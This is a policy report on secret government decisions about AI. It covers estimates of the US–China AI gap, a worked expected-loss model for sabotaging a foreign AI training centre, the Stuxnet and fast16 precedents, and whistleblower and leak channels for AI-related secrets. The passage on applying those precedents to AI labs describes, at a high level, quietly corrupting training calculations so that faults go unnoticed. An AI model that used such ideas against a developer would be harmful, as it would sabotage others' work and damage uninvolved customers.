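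China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, which sounds much smaller than eight months. But the best models now score near 100% on many tests, so a small difference in scores can hide a large difference on harder work. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* adds that Chinese developers are also competing in other areas, so the size of the gap depends on which area is measured. CAISI compared only publicly released models, and the leading laboratories have stronger unreleased ones. An intelligence agency might know about these, but outsiders could not check its account.

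The same results can support opposite headlines. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) found the Chinese model well behind the best American models at hacking. Kimi K3 achieved the most serious kind of break-in on none of 41 browser flaws, while the leading models averaged 20. Yet in one of ten attempts it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. An official could truthfully tell Congress that China was far behind, or that a Chinese model could already attack weakly defended networks by itself.

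### Who benefits from each answer

Former national security adviser Jake Sullivan put the American lead over China in AI at about six months in October 2026 (The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development*, 2026). A witness at a congressional hearing described by AEI said that people generally considered China about seven months behind. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, said in December that he usually heard a figure of seven months, and used it to argue against selling Nvidia's chips to China (IANS's *Pottinger*, 2026). The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it appears, because the last two speakers were repeating a common view rather than measuring the gap.

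People with opposite aims can use the same number:

| Who | How a small gap helps | How a large gap helps |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies | Supports requests for money and powers | Suggests they have protected American secrets |
| American AI companies | Supports lighter rules at home and tighter limits on rivals | Reassures investors and customers |
| Supporters of chip export controls | Makes tighter controls look urgent | Suggests the controls work |
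| Opponents of the controls | Suggests the controls have failed | Makes chip sales look harmless |
| Chinese developers and officials | Brings prestige and customers | Weakens the case for sanctions or sabotage |

Anthropic, for example, urged tighter export controls in July 2026. It said that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, the training of one model on another's answers (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). The company would benefit commercially from weaker rivals, but it can also see misuse of its own models that outsiders cannot. Critics sometimes accuse the agencies of the opposite bias. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that they underestimate America's adversaries.

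Almost everyone has a motive, so asking how someone reached a number is more useful than asking about their motives. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, which made it harder to pick tests that favoured a particular answer. An intelligence agency could do the same in secret by recording in advance its tests and how much weight each one gets, so that a cleared reviewer could later check whether anyone had changed them.

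### How a small change in an estimate can reverse a decision

Suppose a president is deciding whether to sabotage a foreign AI training centre. Sabotage would cause a loss of 30, counting the operation and the likely retaliation. If the centre produces a dangerous model, the loss will be 100 in the same units, and sabotage would prevent all of it.

If p is the probability that the centre will succeed, sabotage avoids an expected loss of p × 100. Sabotage looks justified when that loss exceeds 30, so p must be higher than 30%. At 20%, the president would spend 30 to avoid an expected loss of 20, and should leave the centre alone. At 40%, the expected loss is 40, and sabotage looks worthwhile.

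In the official vocabulary, "unlikely" covers everything from 20% to 45%, so analysts could use the same word before and after this change. The president would read both times that success was unlikely, although the two estimates support opposite decisions.

The rule on explaining changed judgments is the safeguard most likely to catch it, provided the analysts give numbers. They would then have to explain what new information or reasoning had led them to double the probability. An intercepted message about a successful test might be a good explanation, but a weak explanation would invite questions from the intelligence committees. If the analysts wrote only "unlikely", they could say that their judgment had not changed. The rule is much weaker for a first estimate because there is no earlier judgment to compare it with.

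A dissenting note would help if another agency still put the probability at 20%. The ombudsman would help only if an analyst complained, and analysts who had raised the figure to please their superiors would have little reason to complain.

None of these safeguards covers the president's own judgment of the stakes. If sabotage worked only half the time, it would avoid an expected loss of 20 even at a probability of 40%, and would no longer be worth its cost. A president who wanted to act could leave the estimate at 20% and instead declare that a dangerous model would cause a loss of 200. That would lower the threshold to 15%, and the sabotage would look justified even though no one had changed the intelligence.

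## Stuxnet: the covert sabotage of Iran's centrifuges, 2006 to 2012

The closest well-known precedent for sabotaging a foreign AI project is Operation Olympic Games, a secret American and Israeli campaign against Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Its main tool was a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) that security researchers later named Stuxnet. The worm attacked the plant's centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at supersonic speed to concentrate the isotope needed for reactor fuel and, at higher concentrations, for bombs.

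Most of what the public knows about the decisions comes from *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012), a New York Times article based on 18 months of interviews with American, European and Israeli officials, none of whom let Sanger use their names. People who ran a secret programme have reasons to describe it as a success, and outsiders have no published presidential finding to check their account against.

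### How two presidents approved the attacks

In 2006 Iran resumed enriching uranium at Natanz. Vice President Dick Cheney wanted President George W. Bush to consider bombing Iran's nuclear sites, but several military reviews concluded that an attack would inflame the region and might not work. The CIA had been slipping faulty parts into Iran's supplies for years, with little effect. General James Cartwright, who had set up a small cyber unit at the military command responsible for many of America's nuclear forces, joined intelligence officials in proposing an attack on the computers that controlled the Natanz plant. Bush was sceptical, but he had few alternatives and authorised it.

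The operation began with a spying program, called a beacon, that spent months mapping the plant's control system and sending the results to the NSA. The NSA and Unit 8200, its Israeli military counterpart, then wrote the worm. According to Sanger, American officials wanted Israel involved partly for its knowledge of Natanz and partly to convince its government that it did not need to bomb the plant. They tested the worm on centrifuges of the same design as those at Natanz, which Libya had surrendered in 2003. Near the end of Bush's term, officials spread the rubble of one test centrifuge on a conference table in the White House Situation Room.

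Sanger dates the first attacks to 2008, but the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) reports that an earlier version of the worm, which closed valves instead of changing the centrifuges' speed, was apparently active by late 2007. Bush urged Barack Obama to continue the programme. Obama did so, receiving updates every few weeks and authorising the next step each time.

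The most difficult decision came in the summer of 2010, when the worm turned up on computers around the world. Cartwright, CIA director Leon Panetta and Panetta's deputy, Michael Morell, told Obama that a programming error had let it escape on an engineer's computer. One briefer suspected that the Israelis had modified the code, adding that "we don't know if we were part of that activity". Obama asked whether to shut the operation down, said he did not think he had enough information, and ordered the attacks to continue.

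Langner (2013), a German control-systems specialist who analyzed the worm, calls the programming-error explanation a misconception and argues that the attackers had come to accept the risk of discovery. If he is right, Obama's advisers described a deliberate choice to him as an accident. Either way, the president's briefers could not say who had changed the weapon. A U.S. presidential finding covers American agencies, so a partner government can alter a joint operation without Washington's approval.

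### What happened to the centrifuges

The worm changed the speed of the motors in Iran's centrifuges, which normally turned about 1,064 times a second or slightly slower. In the best-understood attack, it sped them up towards 1,410 turns a second for 15 minutes, close to the speed at which the rotors fly apart. It then waited about 27 days, slowed them for 50 minutes, restored the normal speed and eventually began again. The operators saw recordings of normal readings throughout. The planners hoped the Iranians would blame bad parts or incompetence. Sanger's sources said the first failures mystified the Iranians, who fired people and shut down whole groups of 164 machines when a few failed.

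Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010, according to Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, who used reports by international inspectors. That was roughly 12% of the 8,692 installed at the peak in November 2009. Up to 10% of these machines broke in a normal year, but Iran seems to have lost more than that within a few months. Albright and colleagues thought Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation, but they could not confirm that Natanz used the motor controls the worm looked for, and faulty manufacturing remained possible.

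Sanger's officials also spoke of nearly 1,000 centrifuges lost, but out of 5,000 then spinning, which makes the same loss sound almost twice as large. They dated it to the weeks after the worm's discovery in summer 2010, about half a year later than the inspectors' reports suggest. The date matters for judging Obama's decision to continue the operation. In the officials' version, its greatest success came soon after he decided. But if the inspectors' dates are right and there was only one such loss, most of the damage had already happened by then.

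Estimates of the delay vary even more. Internal Obama administration estimates put it at 18 months to two years, though Sanger found experts inside and outside the government who doubted this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* reports that the security company Kaspersky Lab suggested five years or more.

In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), Ivanka Barzashka, then at King's College London, called the evidence of the worm's impact "circumstantial and inconclusive". She found in the inspectors' figures that the plant's performance had improved every year, including the period of the supposed damage. She also argued that Stuxnet may have helped Iran, which learned to protect its sites better while the rest of the world believed the programme had suffered a major setback. The political scientist Jon Lindsay, in *Stuxnet and the Limits of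 Cyber Warfare* (2013), was less dismissive, but thought the worm had at best slowed enrichment temporarily. The Cato Institute, which cites both, notes that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

Barzashka acknowledges that output might have risen faster without the sabotage, so the rise does not prove that the sabotage failed. According to a 2011 analysis by Albright's institute, quoted in the Iran Times, Iran may have had enough material for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges and had already used up about 11,000, so each broken machine was hard to replace. If the aim was partly to keep Israel from bombing Natanz, centrifuge counts cannot measure success. Israel and the United States bombed the plant in June 2025, but nobody can say whether Stuxnet had delayed the attack.

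The sceptics have the better evidence on uranium production. The figure of 18 months to two years came from the government that ran the operation, which has not published its calculation. Barzashka's claim that Stuxnet benefited Iran is also hard to establish, because it depends on what Iran and its opponents would have done without the attack.

### Who had to answer for the operation

Two presidents approved the attacks, so responsibility inside the executive branch was clear, but what Congress knew is much less clear. In June 2012 Senator John McCain said the White House had "never" briefed lawmakers on the attack, according to AFP's *US senator slams White House over cyber leaks* (2012). He thought the president had the authority to order it but should have told a few congressional leaders.

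Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, had apparently heard something about the operation, but after reading half of the book from which Sanger adapted his article, she told the San Francisco Chronicle, "You learn more from the book than I did as chairman", according to emptywheel's *DiFi Admits She Okayed Unleashing 21st Century WMD with Inadequate Details*. The two remarks are compatible if officials gave few details to a handful of leaders, as the covert action law permits, and McCain was not among them. No public record shows what the notice contained or whether it mentioned that the worm might spread.

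The public learned about Stuxnet in stages, and never from the governments responsible. A researcher at the antivirus company VirusBlokAda announced the worm's discovery on a security forum in July 2010. Other specialists worked out that it attacked industrial equipment, and by December Albright and colleagues had linked its settings to Iran's centrifuges. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted problems with "a limited number" of them. The code did not show who had written it, but Sanger identified those responsible in an article in June 2012, more than four years after the first attacks.

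Members of Congress responded mainly to the leak. Feinstein sent Obama a classified letter about it, according to her office's *Feinstein Statement on National Security Leaks* (2012), and McCain (2012) called for a special counsel. The leaders of both intelligence committees promised tougher laws against leaks, according to PBS's *Congress Eyes Crackdown Over Leaks About Secret Programs*. They had some reason for alarm. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, told a Senate hearing that publicising American responsibility was "almost taunting the Iranians to respond", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Security Leaks and Iranian Revenge*. But there was no comparable public inquiry into whether the attack had worked, or why the worm had reached computers unconnected to Iran's nuclear programme.

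The leak investigation led to Cartwright, who had retired in 2011 but kept his top secret clearance. By March 2015 the investigation had stalled because putting him on trial might force the government to confirm a joint operation with Israel, according to The Washington Post's *Leak Investigation Stalled Amid Fears of Prosecution Confirming US-Israel Operation Against Iran* (2015).

Prosecutors eventually avoided the problem by charging Cartwright with lying to the FBI in a 2012 interview, and he pleaded guilty in October 2016. He had falsely denied being a source for Sanger's book and discussing a country with a second reporter, according to *Former Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Pleads Guilty* (US Attorney's Office, District of Maryland). The charging document, *United States of America v. James E. Cartwright* (US Department of Justice, 2016), identifies that country only as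 "Country 1". The government said his unauthorised disclosures took place between January and June 2012. Sanger had begun interviewing officials about a year before that, so Cartwright was probably not the only one who talked.

Cartwright's plea deal suggested a sentence between a $500 fine and six months in prison, according to Just Security's *Why the Cartwright Pardon is More Important Than the Manning Commutation*. Prosecutors asked for two years, according to *Obama’s Pardon of Gen. James Cartwright Is a New Twist* (Maass, 2017). Obama pardoned him in January 2017, before sentencing. The president who had ordered the attacks also decided what should happen to the man who had discussed them with reporters. Nobody is known to have faced any penalty for the conduct of the operation itself.

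### An older program that falsified calculations

In April 2026, researchers at the security company SentinelOne described fast16, a program that attackers had used in 2005. It spread through networks and secretly altered the results of high-precision calculations, including simulations of physical processes. A victim might get faulty research results or build equipment that later failed. *Fast16 Malware* (Schneier, 2026) says that the program was almost certainly made by a state, probably the United States, and was used against Iran.

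The attribution of Fast16 is less certain than that of Stuxnet. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* says only that the United States may have developed it, and notes that leaked NSA hacking tools contained a reference to it. The Chinese security company Antiy dismissed SentinelOne's report as "psychological warfare" meant to show off American abilities.

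Fast16 is technically closer to AI sabotage than Stuxnet is. Training a model is a very long calculation, and someone who corrupted it could leave the developer with a poor model and no obvious culprit. Such sabotage would also be harder to oversee. If the attribution is right, the public learned about fast16 only after 21 years, when most of the officials who could explain the decision had probably left government.

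### How far the precedent applies to AI

Natanz was a single known plant whose machines hardly changed in design, so the attackers could map it for months and rehearse on identical centrifuges. An AI laboratory, by contrast, might divide its work among several data centres, rent computers from other companies and rewrite its software every week. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity, but finding one does not show which model is training inside it or whether another site holds a copy.

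Sabotage may also do much less damage to an AI laboratory than it did to Iran's enrichment plant, because a training run can restart from a saved copy, while a broken centrifuge must be replaced. If a laboratory saves its unfinished model every day, a power cut loses it at most a day of computing, plus the time needed for repairs. If attackers instead corrupt the calculations and nobody notices for 60 days, it may lose all 60. Hidden interference therefore does more harm than a shutdown, unless the attackers destroy chips or power equipment that the laboratory cannot easily replace. Even a short delay could matter in AI, though. CAISI's 2026 comparison put a leading Chinese model about eight months behind the American frontier, so a delay of 18 months would be more than twice that gap.

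A trained model is stored as a file of weights, which a laboratory can copy to many places in hours, whereas enriched uranium like Iran's has to be physically transported. Once the weights have been copied elsewhere, destroying the original data centre will not remove the model. A government that wants to stop a particular model must therefore act before training ends, when the evidence that the model will be dangerous is weakest.

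Natanz belonged to the Iranian state, whereas most advanced AI laboratories are private companies whose data centres may also serve hospitals, banks or foreign customers with no part in the dispute. Stuxnet showed how hard it is to confine the effects of such an attack. It spread so widely partly because it had to infect many computers to have a chance of reaching the plant on a removable drive, according to an extract from Albright and colleagues in D'Ascanio's Red Cross teaching case (2015). A similar worm in a shared data centre could damage the work of uninvolved customers even if it never spread beyond the building.

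A capable AI laboratory would probably discover sabotage sooner, because its engineers watch their training runs closely and have models that are good at finding software flaws. Lindsay points out in Lindsay and Kello's *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014) that Iran had left default passwords in place and known flaws unrepaired. After the worm became public, security experts around the world gave Iran free fixes and advice. Fast16 is evidence against quick discovery, because its makers avoided public exposure for two decades.

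Lindsay also argues that fear of discovery limited what the attackers attempted. They made the plant less efficient instead of wrecking it, because the worm would be useless once the Iranians knew about it. He thinks this dependence on secrecy also makes cyber weapons poor tools for making threats, because a victim who learns which flaw the attacker plans to use can fix it. This is a serious problem for MAIM, which depends on rivals believing in a threat of sabotage.

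Political scientists still disagree about how much such attacks can achieve. In *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, Aanonsen (2025) describes Lennart Maschmeyer's argument that attackers must trade off speed, intensity and control. Jason Healey replies that this argument underrates repeated attacks and attacks on many systems at once. Olympic Games took about two years from proposal to first attack, and a president who believed a rival laboratory was months from a breakthrough would not have that long. Hurrying would leave less time for the tests that might keep the weapon under control. Aanonsen herself argues that Stuxnet created much of the belief that cyber attacks are useful, and she urges similar scepticism about the promises made for AI.

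Obama worried that acknowledging the attacks would give other countries, terrorists and hackers an excuse for their own. Iran later built up its hacking forces, and Aanonsen recounts that it used data-wiping software within two years of understanding what had happened at Natanz. Sanger noted that no country's infrastructure depended more on computers than America's. A rival such as China could retaliate against American AI data centres, or against something unrelated to AI.

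## Whistleblowers and leaks since 2013

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the NSA, gave journalists a large collection of classified documents. The first article based on them, published in The Guardian on 5 June, revealed that the agency was collecting records of nearly all the calls that certain American telephone companies handled. A secret court had approved the programme, and Congress had twice renewed the law behind it. The case shows that formal approval is a weak check when hardly anyone outside can examine the decision.

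### The telephone records programme

The NSA began collecting telephone records in late 2001 on the president's authority alone, according to the *Statement of David Medine* (2014). Medine chaired the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog with access to classified files. In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which considers surveillance requests in secret, approved the programme under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. That section lets the FBI obtain business records that are relevant to an investigation. The court's judges then renewed the approval about every 90 days.

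The records gave the date and length of each call and the numbers involved, but not what people said. An analyst could search only from a number that one of 22 designated officials reasonably suspected was linked to terrorism. The search then covered every number in contact with the first, every number in contact with those, and every number in contact with that second group. If each person had been in contact with 100 others, with no overlap, one search would cover more than a million people.

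Congress renewed Section 215 in 2010 and 2011. The administration provided a classified description for members to read, but in 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not pass it on to the rest of the House. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir." Wyden knew from classified briefings that this was wrong but could not say so in public.

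The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court first approved the NSA's bulk collection of phone records under Section 215 of the Patriot Act in 2006. No judge on the court wrote an opinion explaining why Section 215 covered the programme until August 2013, nearly three months after the Guardian revealed it. In January 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, chaired by David Medine, concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme, because the records had no connection to any particular investigation when the NSA collected them and the law allowed only the FBI to obtain records. The board found no bad faith, and two of its five members disagreed with parts of the analysis.

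The government argued that Congress had accepted its reading by renewing the law. The board replied that this argument "would undermine the public's ability to know what the law is" (quoted in Techdirt, 2014). Voters had not seen the government's reading, so they could not have judged their representatives on it.

The programme's results were also poor. The board found "no instance" in which it had directly helped discover an unknown terrorist plot, according to a summary by Free Government Information. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the programme was unlawful, and Congress ended bulk collection the next month. Under the replacement system, telephone companies kept the records, and the NSA could ask for those connected to a suspect. According to *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* (Setzer, 2020), this system led to one significant investigation between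 2015 and 2019. The NSA suspended it in early 2019.

Officials say the disclosures did serious harm. Clapper told senators in January 2014 that Snowden had committed the most damaging theft of intelligence in American history. In 2016 he added that the disclosures had sped up the spread of commercial encryption by about seven years, an estimate he attributed to the NSA. The House Intelligence Committee reported that year that Snowden had removed about 1.5 million documents, most of them unrelated to Americans' privacy. The published version of its report blacks out much of the evidence of harm, so outsiders cannot check the committee's assessment of the damage. But its point about scope is strong, because the telephone records article rested on a single court order, while many of the other files described spying on foreign targets, which is the NSA's ordinary work.

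### The lawful route for an intelligence employee

Snowden says he raised concerns with colleagues before leaking. The NSA says it found only one relevant email, a question about which legal authorities outrank others. Either way, his complaint would have gone through the official procedure to committees that already knew about the programme.

Under a law passed in 1998 and later extended, the procedure has four steps:

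1. The employee writes to an inspector general, who investigates misconduct within the agencies. The complaint must raise an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse, a violation of law, or a false statement to Congress about an intelligence activity.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible.
3. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the agency's head or the DNI, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees.
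4. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee may contact the committees directly, but must first give notice and obtain instructions on how to do so securely.

An employee of an intelligence contractor can use the same steps. In each case the committees, not the public, receive the complaint.

The best-known case of a blocked complaint arose from the definition of "urgent concern". In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general, found the complaint urgent and credible. But Justice Department lawyers advised that the president's conduct was not an "intelligence activity" under the DNI's authority, and the acting DNI held the complaint back for weeks. Congress received it only after the dispute had become public, and the House later impeached Trump.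 Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020.

The statute now gives the inspector general "sole authority" to decide whether a complaint is an urgent concern. An AI complaint could still fail at this step. If White House staff asked a company to delay a model after the NSA spoke to them privately, the inspector general would have to decide whether this was an intelligence activity. The definition of an urgent concern also excludes "a difference of opinion concerning public policy matters". An NSA analyst who thought the agency was holding back harmless models out of excessive caution might have nothing to report under the law, unless the reasons for the restriction were corrupt.

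A 2012 presidential directive and later laws forbid agencies from punishing employees who use official channels to report wrongdoing, including by revoking their clearances. According to The District Sentinel, Congress excluded intelligence contractors when it made its general whistleblower protections for contractors permanent, more than three years after Snowden's disclosures. It gave them separate protection in 2018. Enforcement, however, remains within the executive branch. A panel of inspectors general can review a case and recommend a remedy, but the agency's head decides whether to provide it. Ordinary private-sector employees who lose their jobs for whistleblowing, by contrast, can often sue.

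### The complaint that took nine months to reach Congress

In the spring of 2025, an intelligence employee accused officials of restricting a highly classified report for political purposes and accused an agency's lawyers of failing to refer a possible crime to the Justice Department. Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026) gives the complainant's side of what followed. Mark Zaid, the lawyer who had sued over the withdrawal of his own security clearance, co-signed it.

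The employee finished submitting the complaint on 21 May. On 4 June the acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, decided that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but she could not tell whether they were credible. On 6 June the employee asked for security instructions from Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence. Three days later Johnson found, based on new evidence, that the first allegation did not appear credible. Nobody told the employee about this finding until February 2026, though it did not affect the employee's right to go to Congress.

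The inspector general's office asked at least monthly for guidance on sending the complaint to Congress. Gabbard's general counsel replied in February 2026 that the law set no deadline, which the complainant's lawyers conceded might be "technically correct". On 2 February The Wall Street Journal revealed the complaint's existence. Gabbard's office provided the guidance that same day, according to The Daily Beast.

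Even then, the Gang of Eight had to hand the complaint back after reading it and could not take notes. Much of it was blacked out. When they asked for the intelligence report at the centre of the dispute, Gabbard's office refused, citing executive privilege, the president's claim to keep advice and deliberations confidential. *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, called the refusal unprecedented for such a report. As of 24 February, the employee still had no instructions for meeting the committees.

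Gabbard called the charge that she had hidden the complaint "a blatant lie" and said she had never possessed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint*. She also said her former acting counsel had never told her that guidance was still outstanding. Newsday reports that Johnson's successor, Christopher Fox, thought the complaint was not urgent and forwarded it only out of respect for Johnson's decision. Fox described the underlying intelligence as the most sensitive his office had ever received in such a case.

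The allegations may therefore have been weak, and the material did need careful handling, but neither explains why eight months passed without instructions on how to deliver it. The official who had to give the instructions led the organisation under scrutiny. The inspector general requested them repeatedly without success, and a news story then prompted their release within a day. To prevent such delays, Congress could set a deadline after which the inspector general may issue the instructions instead.

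Other disputes in 2026 concerned people outside the intelligence agencies. *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs* (Wagner, 2026) reports that the administration considered a large expansion of non-disclosure agreements for federal staff. Virginia Democrats responded with a bill to let whistleblowers sue if agencies disciplined them under such agreements. *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says* (Will, 2026) reports that on 20 November Trump ordered contractors to tell the White House when Congress asks them for information and to withhold whatever the White House tells them to. A company that disobeys could lose its contracts. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert quoted in the article, considers the order unconstitutional. She adds that whistleblower law does not protect a company that loses contracts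 for answering a congressional request. An AI company with federal contracts would face this risk if a congressional committee asked why it had delayed a model.

### The Espionage Act and the missing defence

Someone who gives up on official channels and goes to the press risks prosecution under the Espionage Act of 1917, which makes it a crime to wilfully give information "relating to the national defense" to anyone not entitled to receive it. Each count carries up to ten years in prison. The act covers spoken information if the speaker has reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign country. A separate section protects classified information about codes and communications intelligence, which would include much of what the NSA might learn by testing an AI model's ability to break ciphers.

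Under the Espionage Act, prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant wanted to help an enemy. The act offers no defence for exposing illegal or foolish conduct, though judges can consider motives at sentencing. In 1973, when Daniel Ellsberg's lawyer asked him at trial why he had copied the Pentagon Papers, the judge did not let him answer. The judge later dismissed the case because of government misconduct. In 1988 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Samuel Morison, a naval analyst who had sent satellite photographs to a magazine, and rejected his argument that the act covered only spies.

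Snowden faces two charges under the Espionage Act and one of theft, and has lived in Russia since 2013. His supporters say he could not get a fair trial unless he could argue that the disclosures served the public. The government answers that any official could claim that motive, and that a jury would have to weigh harms that the prosecution could describe only by revealing more secrets. A judge could hear the secret evidence in private, but the jury and the defendant would still need to see enough of it to make the defence meaningful.

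### What an AI company's employee could safely report

Suppose an engineer at an AI company learns that the NSA has quietly asked the company to delay a model, and that the company is helping an intelligence agency sabotage a foreign laboratory. The request came in an ordinary email. The sabotage is classified, and the engineer has a clearance to work on it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of frontier AI developers who report catastrophic dangers to their managers, the state's attorney general or federal authorities. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) summarises the threshold for a catastrophic danger as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An order to withhold a model creates no such danger. The law also excludes risks from lawful federal activity, so it would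 not cover a properly approved sabotage operation, even one that might kill people.

The U.S. Senate's proposed *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover more, protecting reports of any federal offence connected with AI, or of a failure to deal with a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Employees and independent contractors could report to regulators, law enforcement, their managers or any member of Congress. Someone dismissed in retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay. Contracts could not waive these rights, an important protection because AI companies have used confidentiality terms to discourage criticism. Sayidali and colleagues recount that Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company.

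Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* showed no progress beyond the bill's referral to committee by June 2026. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

Even if enacted, the proposal would do little for an engineer who objects to secrecy itself. It protects only a "lawful act" and does not include reporters among the permitted recipients. Telling an uncleared congressional aide about the sabotage would probably not qualify. The bill restrains only employers, so it would not stop an agency from withdrawing a clearance or a prosecutor from bringing charges.

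To report the sabotage, the engineer would have to use the intelligence procedure, which is open to employees of intelligence contractors. In May 2026 the Senate passed a separate bill to strengthen whistleblower protection for federal contractors, and in July the House passed a different version. FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* reports that the House version leaves out intelligence contractors, though a summary by the National Whistleblower Center suggests that it covers them. The House took up the Senate's text on 30 November but postponed the vote, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026).

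| What the engineer does | Protection against dismissal | Risk of prosecution |
|---|---|---|
| Tells California's attorney general that the company's own model could cause a catastrophe | SB 53, if the job and the danger qualify | Low if nothing is classified |
| Tells a senator about the unclassified request to delay the model | Little now; the proposed federal act would help only if the request involved an offence or a danger | Low |
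| Reports the sabotage to the inspector general | The intelligence whistleblower laws | Low if the engineer follows the security rules |
| Tells a reporter about the unclassified request | None of these laws | Low, but the company could sue over a confidentiality agreement |
| Tells a reporter about the sabotage | None | High, under the Espionage Act |

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking or danger to others. An unnecessary restriction on a safe model may involve neither, so the engineer could be right that the NSA had made an expensive mistake and still have no protected way to report it.

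### Why governments tolerate leaks, and who gave leakers the right

Few leaks lead to prosecution. In *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013), the law professor David Pozen counted about a dozen criminal cases against people who leaked to the media in almost a century. He thinks governments tolerate leaks largely because they benefit from them. Senior officials often "plant" secret information to promote a policy or test public reaction. If the government punished every unapproved leak, readers would know that any anonymous official still talking had permission, and planted stories would lose credibility. Tolerance also reassures the public that the worst secrets will come out, which weakens demands for stronger formal oversight.

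Enforcement of leak laws often favours senior officials. Reality Winner, a contractor, was sentenced to more than five years in prison for sending a news site one NSA report on Russian election interference. David Petraeus, a former CIA director who gave his biographer notebooks containing classified information, received probation and a fine, and General Cartwright was pardoned.

The political theorist Rahul Sagar is more troubled by the leaker's position. In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) he argues that judges and legislators are badly placed to check secret decisions, so unauthorised disclosure is often the most effective remedy. But nobody elected the leaker or the editor who decides what to print, and neither can see everything the president sees. Sagar accepts a disclosure if it reveals an abuse of public authority, rests on clear evidence, poses no disproportionate threat to public safety,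 and is limited in scope. He also wants leakers to identify themselves so that the public can judge their motives.

By this standard, Snowden's release of the telephone order is much easier to defend than his removal of the whole collection. He gave his name, and the order was clear evidence. It is less obvious that the order showed an abuse, because judges had approved the programme and the board that called it unlawful found no misconduct.

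Yochai Benkler, another law professor, responded to this kind of worry in 2014 by proposing a legal defence for people who expose serious government error as well as crime. They would have to show that they reasonably believed they had found such error or crime and that they had tried to limit the harm. Benkler argues that security agencies make systematic mistakes that insiders learn to accept, so someone occasionally has to expose them. Sagar's demand that leakers identify themselves is also harsh while the Espionage Act allows no such defence, since those who do so risk prison. The government's democratic legitimacy can be weak too. Voters elected the members of Congress who renewed Section 215, but did not know what those members were renewing.

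Benkler's case for a legal defence for leakers seems stronger for agencies' judgments about AI than for most secrets. An agency is more likely to misjudge a model's abilities than to commit a crime, and hardly any law now protects someone who reveals such a mistake. The defence would still need a limit on publishing attack methods or model weights, which people could misuse whatever the leaker intended.

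### How far leaks can check secret AI decisions

Leaks are more likely when more people know a secret. Suppose, as an invented example, that each insider has a one in 1,000 chance of talking in a given year. If 500 people know about a restriction on an American model, the chance that at least one talks within the year is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. If 30 people know about a sabotage operation, the chance is about 3%. Investigators can also identify a leaker more easily in a small group, which would lower that 3% further.

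Leaks are therefore a better check on restrictions at home than on sabotage abroad, because uncleared engineers, managers and customers can see the effects of a restriction. The press reports of December 2026 on the NSA's scrutiny of models fit this pattern. Sabotage abroad is much less likely to leak in time, though a mistake there could do the most damage. The engineers who see a restriction may also not know the NSA's reasons for it, so their leaks can show that a decision was made without showing whether it was right.

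Those who know the reasons may have their own purposes for leaking them. An official who wants wider powers can tell a reporter that a model nearly broke a cipher and leave out that the attack worked only on a weakened version. A company can leak that the delay was pointless and omit the test that alarmed the agency. Officials can also declassify what suits them. ODNI (2026) released files attacking Atkinson's handling of the 2019 complaint while Congress was still waiting for the intelligence report behind the 2025 complaint. Readers can compare rival leaks, but there may be none if everyone with access is on the same side.

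Snowden's disclosure of the telephone programme included a court order that the government had to acknowledge. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, chaired by David Medine, could then read the classified opinions, question the agencies and publish its conclusions. An anonymous account of an AI test gives the board less to start from, and the board may be unable to investigate. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum.

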